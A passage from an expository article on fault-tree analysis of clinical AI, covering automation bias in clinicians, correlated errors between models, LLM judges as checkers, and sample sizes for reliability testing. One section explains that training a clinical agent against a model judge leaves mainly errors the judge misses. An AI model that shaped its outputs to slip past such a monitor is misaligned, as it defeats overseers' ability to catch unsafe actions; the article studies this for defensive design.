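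On average CORA helped, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. For a fault tree, however, only the decisions in which CORA was wrong matter. The published counts imply that there were 92 of these:

| | All 736 decisions | The 92 in which CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong before seeing CORA's answer | 215 (29%) | 44 (48%) |
| Physician wrong after seeing it | 128 (17%) | 61 (66%) |

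An analyst who used the physicians' average error rate for C would have put 0.29 in the tree, or even 0.17, when the correct figure was 0.66. The table shows two reasons for the gap. The questions that CORA got wrong were also harder for the physicians, whose error rate on them was 48 per cent, compared with 29 per cent overall, before they saw any advice. Seeing CORA's answer then raised the rate to 66 per cent, because 17 of the 48 correct answers became wrong and none of the 44 wrong answers became right.

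Physicians lost only 2 of 25 correct answers when they judged that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but 15 of 23 when at least one citation seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and convincing citations may have been more common on difficult questions, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the very experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5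 per cent. Like the Pakistani trial, the experiment compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice. The 30 per cent error rate in the last 40 mammograms is also high for a real product, although one might expect frequent errors to make radiologists more suspicious.

### When review works

Other studies found that clinicians caught most errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read cases with and without a model's help. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3 per cent, which is close to the invented M. The trial recorded harm from a pathologist adopting the model's error in only 12 of the 120, or 10 per cent. The share may be higher among readings that the pathologist would have got right alone, since the 120 probably include some that the pathologist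 would have got wrong anyway.

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant invented statements in 6.5 per cent of a model's responses. They usually spotted these statements while using the model, and cardiologists working with the model made fewer errors overall. The evidence that they catch invented statements is partly circular, because general cardiologists also did the counting, so the count leaves out anything they missed. Intensive care doctors also did fairly well in the simulated ward described earlier, stopping 83 per cent of unsafe doses. Those doses were extreme, though, and a slightly wrong dose would be harder to spot.

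A person and a model together are sometimes better than either alone, as *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found in a randomised trial. The students must have corrected the model's errors more often than they spoiled its right answers. The paper notes that few experiments have shown such a result. In the dermatology study, by contrast, CORA alone was right in 87.5 per cent of the decisions and did better than the physicians who used it.

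In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians work with AI in one of two ways. The AI gave the first opinion in one and the second opinion in the other. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trial, both ways improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone.

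These results are consistent with the experiments with wrong advice. A system can improve the average decision and still make clinicians worse at catching its errors, as CORA did. A hospital that wants the best average outcome may be right to buy such a system, but the fault tree still has to use the higher miss rate.

### Which level does the evidence support?

The degree of dependence is the share of correct judgements that clinicians lose when the advice is wrong, so it is possible to estimate it from these experiments:

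| Evidence | Correct judgements lost | Position on the THERP scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 75% | above high |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 45% | just below high |
| Chanda and colleagues, all wrong answers | 35% | between moderate and high |
| The same, no citation seemed supportive | 8% | between low and moderate |
| The same, a citation seemed supportive | 65% | above high |
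| Trial in Pakistan | about 32% | between moderate and high |
| Lung pathology trial | 10% or more | between low and moderate, or higher |

The figures for the radiologists and the Pakistani trial are probably too high, because the comparison groups had correct advice. Even so, none of the evidence supports zero dependence, which is what an analyst assumes by multiplying M by the clinician's usual error rate. Moderate dependence is a reasonable starting point for specialists checking the kind of material they read every day. High dependence is a safer assumption for inexperienced staff and for systems that give persuasive reasons for their recommendations.

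The choice changes the results for the potassium system. Suppose that the rule-based dose check is still in place and is independent of the clinician. With the same invented numbers as before:

| Dependence between clinician and model | Chance of a harmful dose | Reduction if the model never erred |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.00055 | 9% |
| Moderate | 0.00069 | 27% |
| High | 0.00102 | 51% |

The first row shows the earlier result, in which a better model made little difference. With high dependence, the model's errors cause about half of the harm, and the physicians' review that Mercolli and colleagues proposed to rely on compensates much less for a weak model.

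### Two nurses instead of one

Hospitals tried to solve a similar problem long before they used AI. In many children's wards, a second nurse must check each dose of medicine before the patient receives it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 young patients. Nurses nearly always did the second check when the rules required it, but the check was rarely independent. It was usually primed, meaning that the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded.

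Primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with a single nurse. Westbrook and colleagues calculated that these checks took 6.4 minutes each on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Doses that nurses double-checked without being required to had fewer and less serious errors. This could be because a check works better when a nurse sees a reason for it, or because careful nurses choose to do more checks, and observation alone cannot establish which.

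*Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) reports a randomised simulation of independent checks, in which the second nurse starts afresh. These checks improved error detection for experienced nurses but not for those early in their careers, and added about five minutes per set of medicines. The paper also warns of social loafing, in which people make less effort because someone else shares the task. Social loafing would lower both nurses' performance, so adding a second check can make the first less effective.

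A clinician who confirms a recommended dose is in the position of the primed nurse, because both see the answer before they check it. If this arrangement gives no added protection with two trained nurses, it would be optimistic to draw an AND gate that assumes strong protection from a clinician checking a model.

### Taking a human reader away

In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI tested using an AI system to decide which mammograms need both. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading without AI or to the new procedure, in which the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read mammograms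 scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Take "screening misses a cancer" as the top event, with three basic events:

- J: the first reader misses the cancer
- K: the second reader misses it
- L: the AI gives the cancer a score below 10

With standard double reading, simplified so that either reader can raise the alarm, the tree is J · K. In the new procedure, the first reader has to miss the cancer, and the second has to miss it too or never see it:

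J · (K + L) = J · K + J · L

The new procedure keeps the old minimal cut set, {J, K}, and adds another, {J, L}, so if all else stayed the same, it could only miss more cancers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first reader misses 30 of every 100 cancers and the second misses half of those, so standard reading misses 15. The AI gives a low score to 10 of the 100. If the readers perform as before, the new procedure misses 3 of these 10 and 13.5 of the other 90, or 16.5 in total.

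The trial did not find such an increase. Its main measure was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that the new procedure was non-inferior, or not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Sensitivity was higher with AI than the 73.8 per cent in the standard group, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, according to epocrates. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent, and an earlier analysis had found that screening with AI detected 29 per cent more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

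AusDoc's headline claim that AI cut interval cancers by 12 per cent is too strong. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The result does show that the AI procedure was at least about as safe as double reading, with far less work.

The algebra was correct, but the probabilities did not stay the same. The readers in the AI group saw the score and the highlighted areas, so they probably missed fewer of the cancers that the AI had flagged. In the invented example, the two procedures would miss the same number of cancers if the readers missed 12 of the 90 high-scoring cancers instead of 13.5. But if the 10 low-scoring cancers were so hard to see that the single reader missed them all, the readers of the other 90 could miss only 5 for the procedures to be equal. Whether it is safe to remove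 a reader depends on the probability of missing a cancer given its score, which the fault tree does not provide.

The trial measured the combined effect, including any automation bias in readers who saw a low score and looked less carefully. This makes it much stronger evidence than an experiment with planted errors. But it applies to one AI product in one country's screening programme, and a different model might give low scores to the same cancers that radiologists tend to miss.

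### Making the review more independent

**Explanations.** Showing clinicians the system's reasons may not help them catch a wrong recommendation. Clinicians use an explanation as evidence for the recommendation, but a model can also produce one for a wrong answer. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnosis presented, even though the explanations contained errors. The supportive citations in the dermatology study had a similar effect.

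A clinician who reads only the model's summary cannot notice what it left out. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify, which is a reason to display the potassium level and kidney function next to the recommended dose. In a preliminary analysis, Yang and Park also found less dependence between two actions when operators performed them in different areas of the display. Access to the data is not enough by itself, since the radiologists in the 2023 experiment had the mammograms in front of them and still followed wrong suggestions. It also does not help when the record itself is wrong (event D).

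None of the experiments with wrong advice varied how much time clinicians had, so they cannot show how much a longer review would help. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and many still missed the errors. Many clinicians have less time than that to spend on a recommendation and would probably miss more.

**Training and experience.** Twenty hours of AI training did not protect the physicians in Pakistan. Clinical experience seems to help more. It did not reliably halve the difficulties of either the radiologists or the nurses, but when the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists kept more than twice as many correct grades as the least experienced. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that seniority had a strong protective effect, but calls for larger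 studies to confirm it. Junior staff are therefore the least able to check the AI, even if a hospital gives it to them because they need the most help.

The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, so that people can oversee them effectively, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. An amending law has postponed the requirements for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The oversight requirement now applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028.

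**Warnings about doubtful answers.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians who had trained in AI. They diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation's likely accuracy. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other physicians' (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the best evidence here for any remedy, but the rating averaged three other language models' judgements. Part of the protection therefore came from software, and that part would disappear for errors that all the models share.

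If clinicians record their own answer before they see the model's, the recommendation cannot influence that answer, but it can still influence their final decision. The dermatologists answered first and still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that conflicted with CORA's wrong ones. Everett and colleagues found that clinicians improved whether the AI's opinion came first or second, so the order alone may matter little.

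Under a stricter rule, a third person who has seen neither answer would decide whenever the clinician and the system disagree, so clinicians could not simply change their answer. In the dermatology study, this rule would have sent a third person all 48 cases in which the physician was right and CORA was wrong, compared with the 31 in which the physician held firm. It would also have sent on the 171 cases in which the physician was wrong and CORA was right, so at least 219 of 736 decisions (30 per cent) would have needed a third opinion. Both were wrong in another 44 cases, which the rule would have sent on only if their wrong answers differed.

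## Does a second program count as an independent check?

Few hospitals could find a third person to settle 30 per cent of all decisions, as the rule for disagreements would have required in the dermatology study. A second program could check every recommendation at almost no cost, and fatigue and time pressure would not affect it. The potassium system already has such a program, the rule-based dose check. The calculations so far are based on the assumption that its chance of missing an error, R, is the same whether or not the model has failed. That assumption is harder to defend when the second program is also a learned model, because two models tend to be wrong about the same patients.

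### Why two models fail together

Suppose that a hospital runs two models from different developers, and that each recommends a harmful dose for 2 per cent of patients. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same patient in 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of cases, or 0.04 per cent. But some patients are harder to treat than others. Suppose that one patient in ten is hard, with these invented error rates:

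| | Easy patients (90%) | Hard patients (10%) | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model errs | 0.5% | 15.5% | 2% |
| Second model errs | 0.5% | 15.5% | 2% |
| Both err | 0.0025% | 2.4% | 0.24% |

Within each group the models err independently, so multiplying their error rates is correct there. Over all patients, however, both models err together in 0.24 per cent of cases, six times as often as multiplying their overall error rates predicts. This happens whenever the same patients are hard for both models, even if the models share no code or training data.

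If the first model has made an error, there is a 78 per cent chance that the patient is a hard case. This raises the second model's chance of also being wrong from its usual 2 per cent to 12 per cent, so the second model does not count as an independent check.

Eckhardt and Lee derived the general rule in 1985 for programs that separate teams write from the same specification, and Littlewood and Miller extended it in 1989. Each program has some probability of failing on a given case, which is higher for some cases than for others. Averaged over all cases:

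P(both fail) = average for program 1 × average for program 2 + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two programs tend to fail on the same cases, and negative if each tends to do well on the cases where the other does badly. In the example it is 0.002025, so the probability that both programs fail is 0.0004 + 0.002025 = 0.002425.

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that the same cases are hard for every team. The covariance then cannot be negative, so two programs fail together at least as often as the independent figure. Littlewood and Miller dropped this assumption, because teams that use different methods may find different cases hard. Suppose the second model erred on 2.2 per cent of the easy patients and only 0.2 per cent of the hard ones. Its average would still be 2 per cent, but both models would err on only 0.013 per cent of patients, a third of the independent figure. A hospital choosing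 a second program should therefore ask which patients it gets wrong, as well as how many.

### The beta factor

A hospital rarely knows a model's error rate for every kind of patient. Engineers have the same problem with duplicate pumps and valves, and a common shortcut is the beta factor, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with its twin. If each component fails with probability Q, the shared cause contributes βQ, and each component fails for reasons of its own with probability (1 − β)Q:

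P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q = 0.02 and β = 0.1, this gives 0.002 + 0.000324 = 0.0023, close to the 0.0024 in the example. In a fault tree, the analyst draws the shared cause as a separate event beneath both models. It is then a single point of failure for the pair, like the valve in the water supply. Although β is only 0.1, the shared cause accounts for 86 per cent of the joint failures.

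The shortcut can mislead when a model improves. Suppose the developers of both models eliminate every error on easy patients. Each model's error rate falls from 2 to 1.55 per cent, but joint failures fall by only 1 per cent, because nearly all of them involve hard patients. The correct β therefore rises to about 0.14. An analyst who kept β at 0.1 would report that joint failures had fallen by a quarter. An estimate of β is valid only for the versions of the models used to measure it.

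### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson published the classic test of independence in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, without working together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs.

The versions were very reliable, failing on average on 7 inputs in 10,000, and six of them never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently, and on two inputs eight versions failed at once. The students had not copied from each other, but different students had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. An experiment with one small program written by students can't show how large the effect is elsewhere,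 but it does show that separate development is not enough to justify multiplying failure probabilities.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers train language models on much of the same text, so one would expect more overlap than among the students. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models gave the same wrong answer in 42 per cent of their shared errors, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

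Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that buys two of the best models may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because examiners write wrong options to be tempting, and two strangers who both answered wrongly would also agree more than a third of the time. The 60 per cent is also not an estimate of β, because it describes which wrong answers the models gave, not how often both were wrong. It still matters to a hospital that compares two recommendations, since the comparison reveals a joint error only if the wrong answers differ. If 60 per cent of the joint errors in the invented example were identical, 0.15 per cent of all recommendations would be wrong without any disagreement to warn the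 staff, who would also have to resolve disagreements about 3.6 per cent of patients.

Adding more models may not help much. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 70 per cent of the time would be right on about 95 per cent. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

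The closest evidence in medicine comes from Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), who have since revised their study, *First, do NOHARM*, with newer models. They took 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, and had physicians rate 4,249 possible actions as appropriate or harmful. Depending on the model, 2.9 to 24.6 per cent of cases contained an error that could cause severe harm. Doing nothing could have caused such harm in 37 per cent of cases.

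Wu and colleagues combined models in three ways: one model reviewed its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or a final model merged several answers. Reviewing another model's answer scored 2.6 percentage points higher than self-review, on a scale that gives more weight to severe errors. They take this as a sign that different models make partly uncorrelated errors. But the choice of the last model mattered more, and some combinations did no better than the best single model. One reason may be that a model that revises answers can make a correct one wrong. A check that can only block recommendations cannot do this, although it can still block a correct one.

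The study also included 101 generalist physicians, who could consult GPT-5.4 on some of their cases. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' plans or GPT-5.4's. Wu and colleagues conclude that people and models make complementary errors. But part of the gain is automatic, because two lists together leave out less than either one alone, and most of the models' severe errors were omissions.

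### Model judges and fixed rules

So far, both models have answered the same question. A hospital can instead use the second model as a judge, which receives the first model's work and flags errors in it. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, a preprint, tested six such judges in a simulated record system. The AI agents there look up laboratory results and place orders, including orders for potassium. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies of them, each with a single error. She also wrote a conventional program that checks each run against fixed rules, using the full record. The table shows the share of errors that each method caught when the judges had all the available information:

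| Injected error | Number | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Clinical value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 100% | 90% |
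| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the judges caught 97 per cent of the errors. If they had missed errors independently, about 4 per cent (0.29 × 0.13) would have got past both, and they would have caught 96 per cent. The closeness of these two figures does not by itself show that rules and judges are independent checks.

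The table shows that the match is largely a coincidence. The checker missed every wrong code and most wrong units, but the judges caught all of these, which makes the covariance slightly negative overall. Misreported values were hard for both, and about a fifth of them got past both the checker and the judges. No other errors did. In a hospital where most errors were misreported values, the combination would catch closer to 80 per cent of errors than 97 per cent. The result depends on the mix of errors, which Ghafouri chose, and real systems will have a different mix.

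The figures probably also overstate how well the checker catches errors, because the same person designed the rules and the errors. Correct runs entered the study only if they passed the checker, so its false alarm rate is unknown.

Adding more judges helped far less than adding rules. Ghafouri measures a judge by its paired discrimination, which is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of matching correct runs it flags. A score of 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The best single judge scored 0.81 and all six together about 0.85. On average, a judge missed 16 per cent of the errors. Six independent judges with that miss rate would let about 6 per cent of errors past a majority vote, but these six let 13 per cent past because they tended to miss the same ones. Medical training did not help. MedGemma, a model adapted for medicine, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that the other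 five judges all caught.

### What the judge has to receive

A judge can only find an error that shows in the material it receives. When Ghafouri gave the judges only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56 per cent of correct runs and about the same share of faulty runs, so their discrimination was about zero. Without the test on correct runs, the share of faulty runs flagged could have passed for a useful detection rate. Discrimination rose when the judges also received the agent's actions, and by a further 0.39 when they received the data the record system had returned.

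Adding the agent's own reasoning did not improve the overall result, and it reduced detection of misreported values by 0.18. The supportive citations in the dermatology study may have affected physicians in a similar way. Ghafouri also read 40 verdicts in which a judge wrongly called a run safe. In nine of them, the judge's explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record. A hospital might therefore do better to have a conventional program compare the two values than to rely on the judge's overall verdict.

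Even a judge with good discrimination raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Ghafouri calculates that if 1 per cent of runs contained an error, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. If 5 per cent of runs did, 63 per cent of the warnings would be correct. With the 2 per cent error rate invented for the potassium model, the same calculation gives about 40 per cent. Clinicians who receive mostly false warnings may stop reading them.

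How much a judge would add to the potassium system depends on the other checks. Suppose the judge missed 13 per cent of the model's errors, independently of the clinician and the dose check. With the invented numbers, it would reduce the chance of a harmful dose from 0.00055 to 0.00051 if the clinician's errors were independent of the model's, and from 0.00102 to 0.00057 if there were high dependence between clinician and model. In both cases nearly all of the remaining risk would come from wrong records (D), which the judge could not detect either.

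A developer can also destroy a check's independence by using it in training. Ghafouri mentions Doctor-R1, a clinical agent whose developers trained it with rewards from a model judge, partly for safety. This training should reduce the errors that the judge can detect, which is good for patients, but the errors that remain will mostly be ones that the judge misses. If the hospital then uses the same judge on the ward, the judge will miss a much larger share of the agent's errors than it would have before training. The same would happen to the potassium system's dose check if developers adjusted the model until its doses stayed within the limits.

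### Checking for what is missing

Most of the severe errors in the study by Wu and colleagues were omissions, which are also the hardest errors for model judges to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested judges on clinical notes like those AI scribes write from recordings of consultations. They made 298 pairs of notes in which one version lacked a fact that the consultation had established, and 202 pairs in which one version contained an added or altered statement. They counted how often a judge gave the flawed note the lower score, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by guessing.

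Across eight judge designs, the result was 79 to 94 per cent for added or altered statements but only 50 to 63 per cent for omissions. When the judges were given one note at a time, as they would be in a hospital, no design flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than perfect notes. Rewording the instructions or taking votes changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did not make them better at distinguishing notes with omissions from perfect ones.

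Fox and colleagues think the reason is that the question "is anything missing?" gives a model nothing to examine. They had more success when the software first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, though it still missed most of the notes with omissions. One version detected 24.6 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of clean notes. Another detected 36.9 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent. The lead author works for Composo, an AI company, and the methods are the team's own, so an outside test would be useful.

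Ghafouri's judges did much better with skipped laboratory checks, and a majority of the judges caught 95 per cent of these. The two results are compatible because her tasks had a definite list of required steps, so the judges could look for a particular one. For the potassium system, a hospital could write a rule that lists every patient with a low potassium level and no order for potassium. A simple program could then find these omissions, but only for needs that somebody thought of in advance.

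Physicians may not share the model judge's weakness at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed notes with planted errors and caught omissions about as often as other errors. If that holds more widely, a clinician and a model judge would miss partly different errors, and a hospital would gain more from combining them than from adding a second model judge.

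### When the software checks the clinician

The clinician can instead decide first and have the software look for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool of this kind called AI Consult. Clinicians still make every decision, and the language model GPT-4o reviews what they write as they fill in the patient's record. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, or a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

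The tree for this arrangement is:

- The patient receives the wrong treatment (AND gate)
  - The clinician's plan is wrong
  - Nothing corrects it (OR gate)
    - The software raises no alert
    - The clinician does not act on the alert

Clinicians who decide first are less exposed to automation bias, but the software depends on them for its information. If a clinician fails to notice a symptom, the record will omit it, and the software will judge the plan without that information. One oversight can then cause both a wrong plan and a missing alert.

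*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

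The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 per cent of visits, so most errors remained. The raters found treatment errors in 68 per cent of the visits that ended with a red signal for treatment and in 34 per cent of those that ended with a green one, so a green signal is weak evidence that the treatment is right. The ratings are also uncertain, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance on whether it contained an error.

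Clinicians also ignored many alerts at first. In the early weeks, 35 to 40 per cent of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software ran but clinicians could not see its alerts. The share fell to 20 per cent only after Penda made the tool faster and more reliable, began coaching clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues. The reduction in treatment errors during the first month was about 4 per cent, which could have been chance.

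The clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first signal was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent, while it stayed at 45 to 50 per cent in the comparison group. As clinicians learn, a growing share of their remaining mistakes are ones the software does not flag, as also happens when a model is trained against a judge. Patients are better off, but a hospital that measured the tool's miss rate in the first month should measure it again later.

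A later randomised trial in the same network, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care, or death. It occurred in 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others.

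After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, possibly because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without. Expert reviewers found better records in the group with AI Consult, including more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. The trial supports the earlier finding that the tool improves what clinicians write down, but does not show that patients recover more often.

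Software that checks a clinician can also cause harm by persuading the clinician to change a correct plan, and this failure needs its own fault tree. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4 per cent at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of these cases, partly in 57 per cent, and not at all in 23 per cent. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28 per cent, presumably because many clinicians had followed good advice only in part. The event "the clinician does not act on the alert" therefore deserves at least as much attention as the errors the software misses.

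AI Consult can matter a great deal in individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi who heard an abnormal heart sound in an infant and credits the tool with helping her catch it. She says that on any other day she would have missed it and sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Such cases are too rare to change the results of a trial with fewer than 10,000 patients. Simulations suggested that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as hospital admission or death, and the researchers decided not to extend theirs.

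## How reliable must the model be, and can that be shown?

Few hospitals could run a trial as large as the Nairobi researchers would have needed to detect an effect on rare harms. With a fault tree, an analyst can instead set a tolerable rate of harm, work backwards through the gates to the highest error rate the model may have, and test whether the model stays within that rate. This test needs fewer cases because errors are much more common than harm. But the permitted error rate depends on what the analyst assumes about the rest of the tree.

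### Working backwards from a target

Suppose the hospital with the invented potassium system decides that at most 1 recommendation in 10,000 may lead to a harmful dose. The system has two minimal cut sets, a wrong record and a triple failure, so the target is:

D + M × C × R ≤ 0.0001

With the invented D of 0.0005, wrong records alone cause five times as much harm as the target allows, so even a model that never errs can't meet the target. The first requirement from the calculation therefore applies to the hospital's records.

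Suppose the hospital cuts D to 0.00001 through better record-keeping and tests of fresh blood. That leaves 0.00009 for the triple failure, and the limit for the model is:

M ≤ 0.00009 / (C × R)

The result depends on how many of the model's errors get past the checks. The table uses the invented miss rates from earlier, including the 0.525 for a clinician whose misses depend highly on the model's:

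| Checks on the model | Share of model errors that get through | Highest permitted M |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician and dose check, both independent | 0.0025 | 0.036 (1 in 28) |
| The same, clinician moderately dependent | 0.0093 | 0.0097 (1 in 103) |
| The same, clinician highly dependent | 0.026 | 0.0034 (1 in 292) |
| None | 1 | 0.00009 (1 in 11,111) |

The invented model, with an M of 0.02, is good enough in the first row, but in the third it errs nearly six times as often as allowed. A manufacturer can't know how accurate the model has to be until somebody has studied the clinicians.

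How to divide the 0.0001 between records and model is also a choice. If the hospital could only get D down to 0.00005, the model would have to be right more often, and M could be at most 0.02 even with two independent checks.

Medical device manufacturers already do a rougher version of this. The Johner Institute, a consultancy that advises them, describes a method that starts with a table of the highest acceptable probability for each severity of harm and traces the causes back to the software. It says the probability classes in such tables usually span two orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate isn't needed. But in the potassium example, the permitted M differs by a factor of 400 between the first and last rows, which is wider than one class.

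### The rule of three

To find out whether a model meets its limit, the hospital can run it on cases where experts know the right dose. Suppose that the model's true error rate is p and that the hospital tests it on n independent cases. The chance that the model gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The hospital wants a model at the limit to pass by luck no more than 1 time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

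Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and ln(0.05) is −2.996. Dividing by −p reverses the inequality:

n ≥ 3 / p (approximately)

According to the rule of three, if a model makes no errors in n cases, the upper limit on its error rate is about 3 / n at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a model meets the limits of 0.036, 0.0034 and 0.00009 therefore requires about 83, 875 and 33,000 cases without an error, respectively.

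The 95 per cent means that a model that is too unreliable will fail the test at least 19 times out of 20. It is not the probability that a model that passed meets the limit, which also depends on how good such models usually are.

A test that allows no errors is harsh on good models. The invented model with an M of 0.02 is well within the limit of 0.036, but its chance of getting 83 cases right in a row is 0.98 to the power of 83, or 19 per cent. The hospital would reject it four times out of five. To be fairer, it can allow some errors and use more cases, which replaces the 3 in the formula with a larger number:

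| Errors allowed | Number that replaces 3 | Cases for M ≤ 0.036 | Cases for M ≤ 0.0034 | Cases for M ≤ 0.00009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 83 | 875 | 33,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 132 | 1,380 | 53,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 175 | 1,840 | 70,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 | 471 | 4,950 | 188,000 |

With 471 cases and up to 10 errors allowed, the invented model would pass about two times in three.

The hospital has to choose a row before the test begins. If it adds cases each time the model fails, an unreliable model gets several chances to pass by luck. If the developers correct the model after seeing its errors, the result is a new model, and the hospital needs new cases to test it because the old ones were used to make the corrections.

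### The other numbers need evidence too

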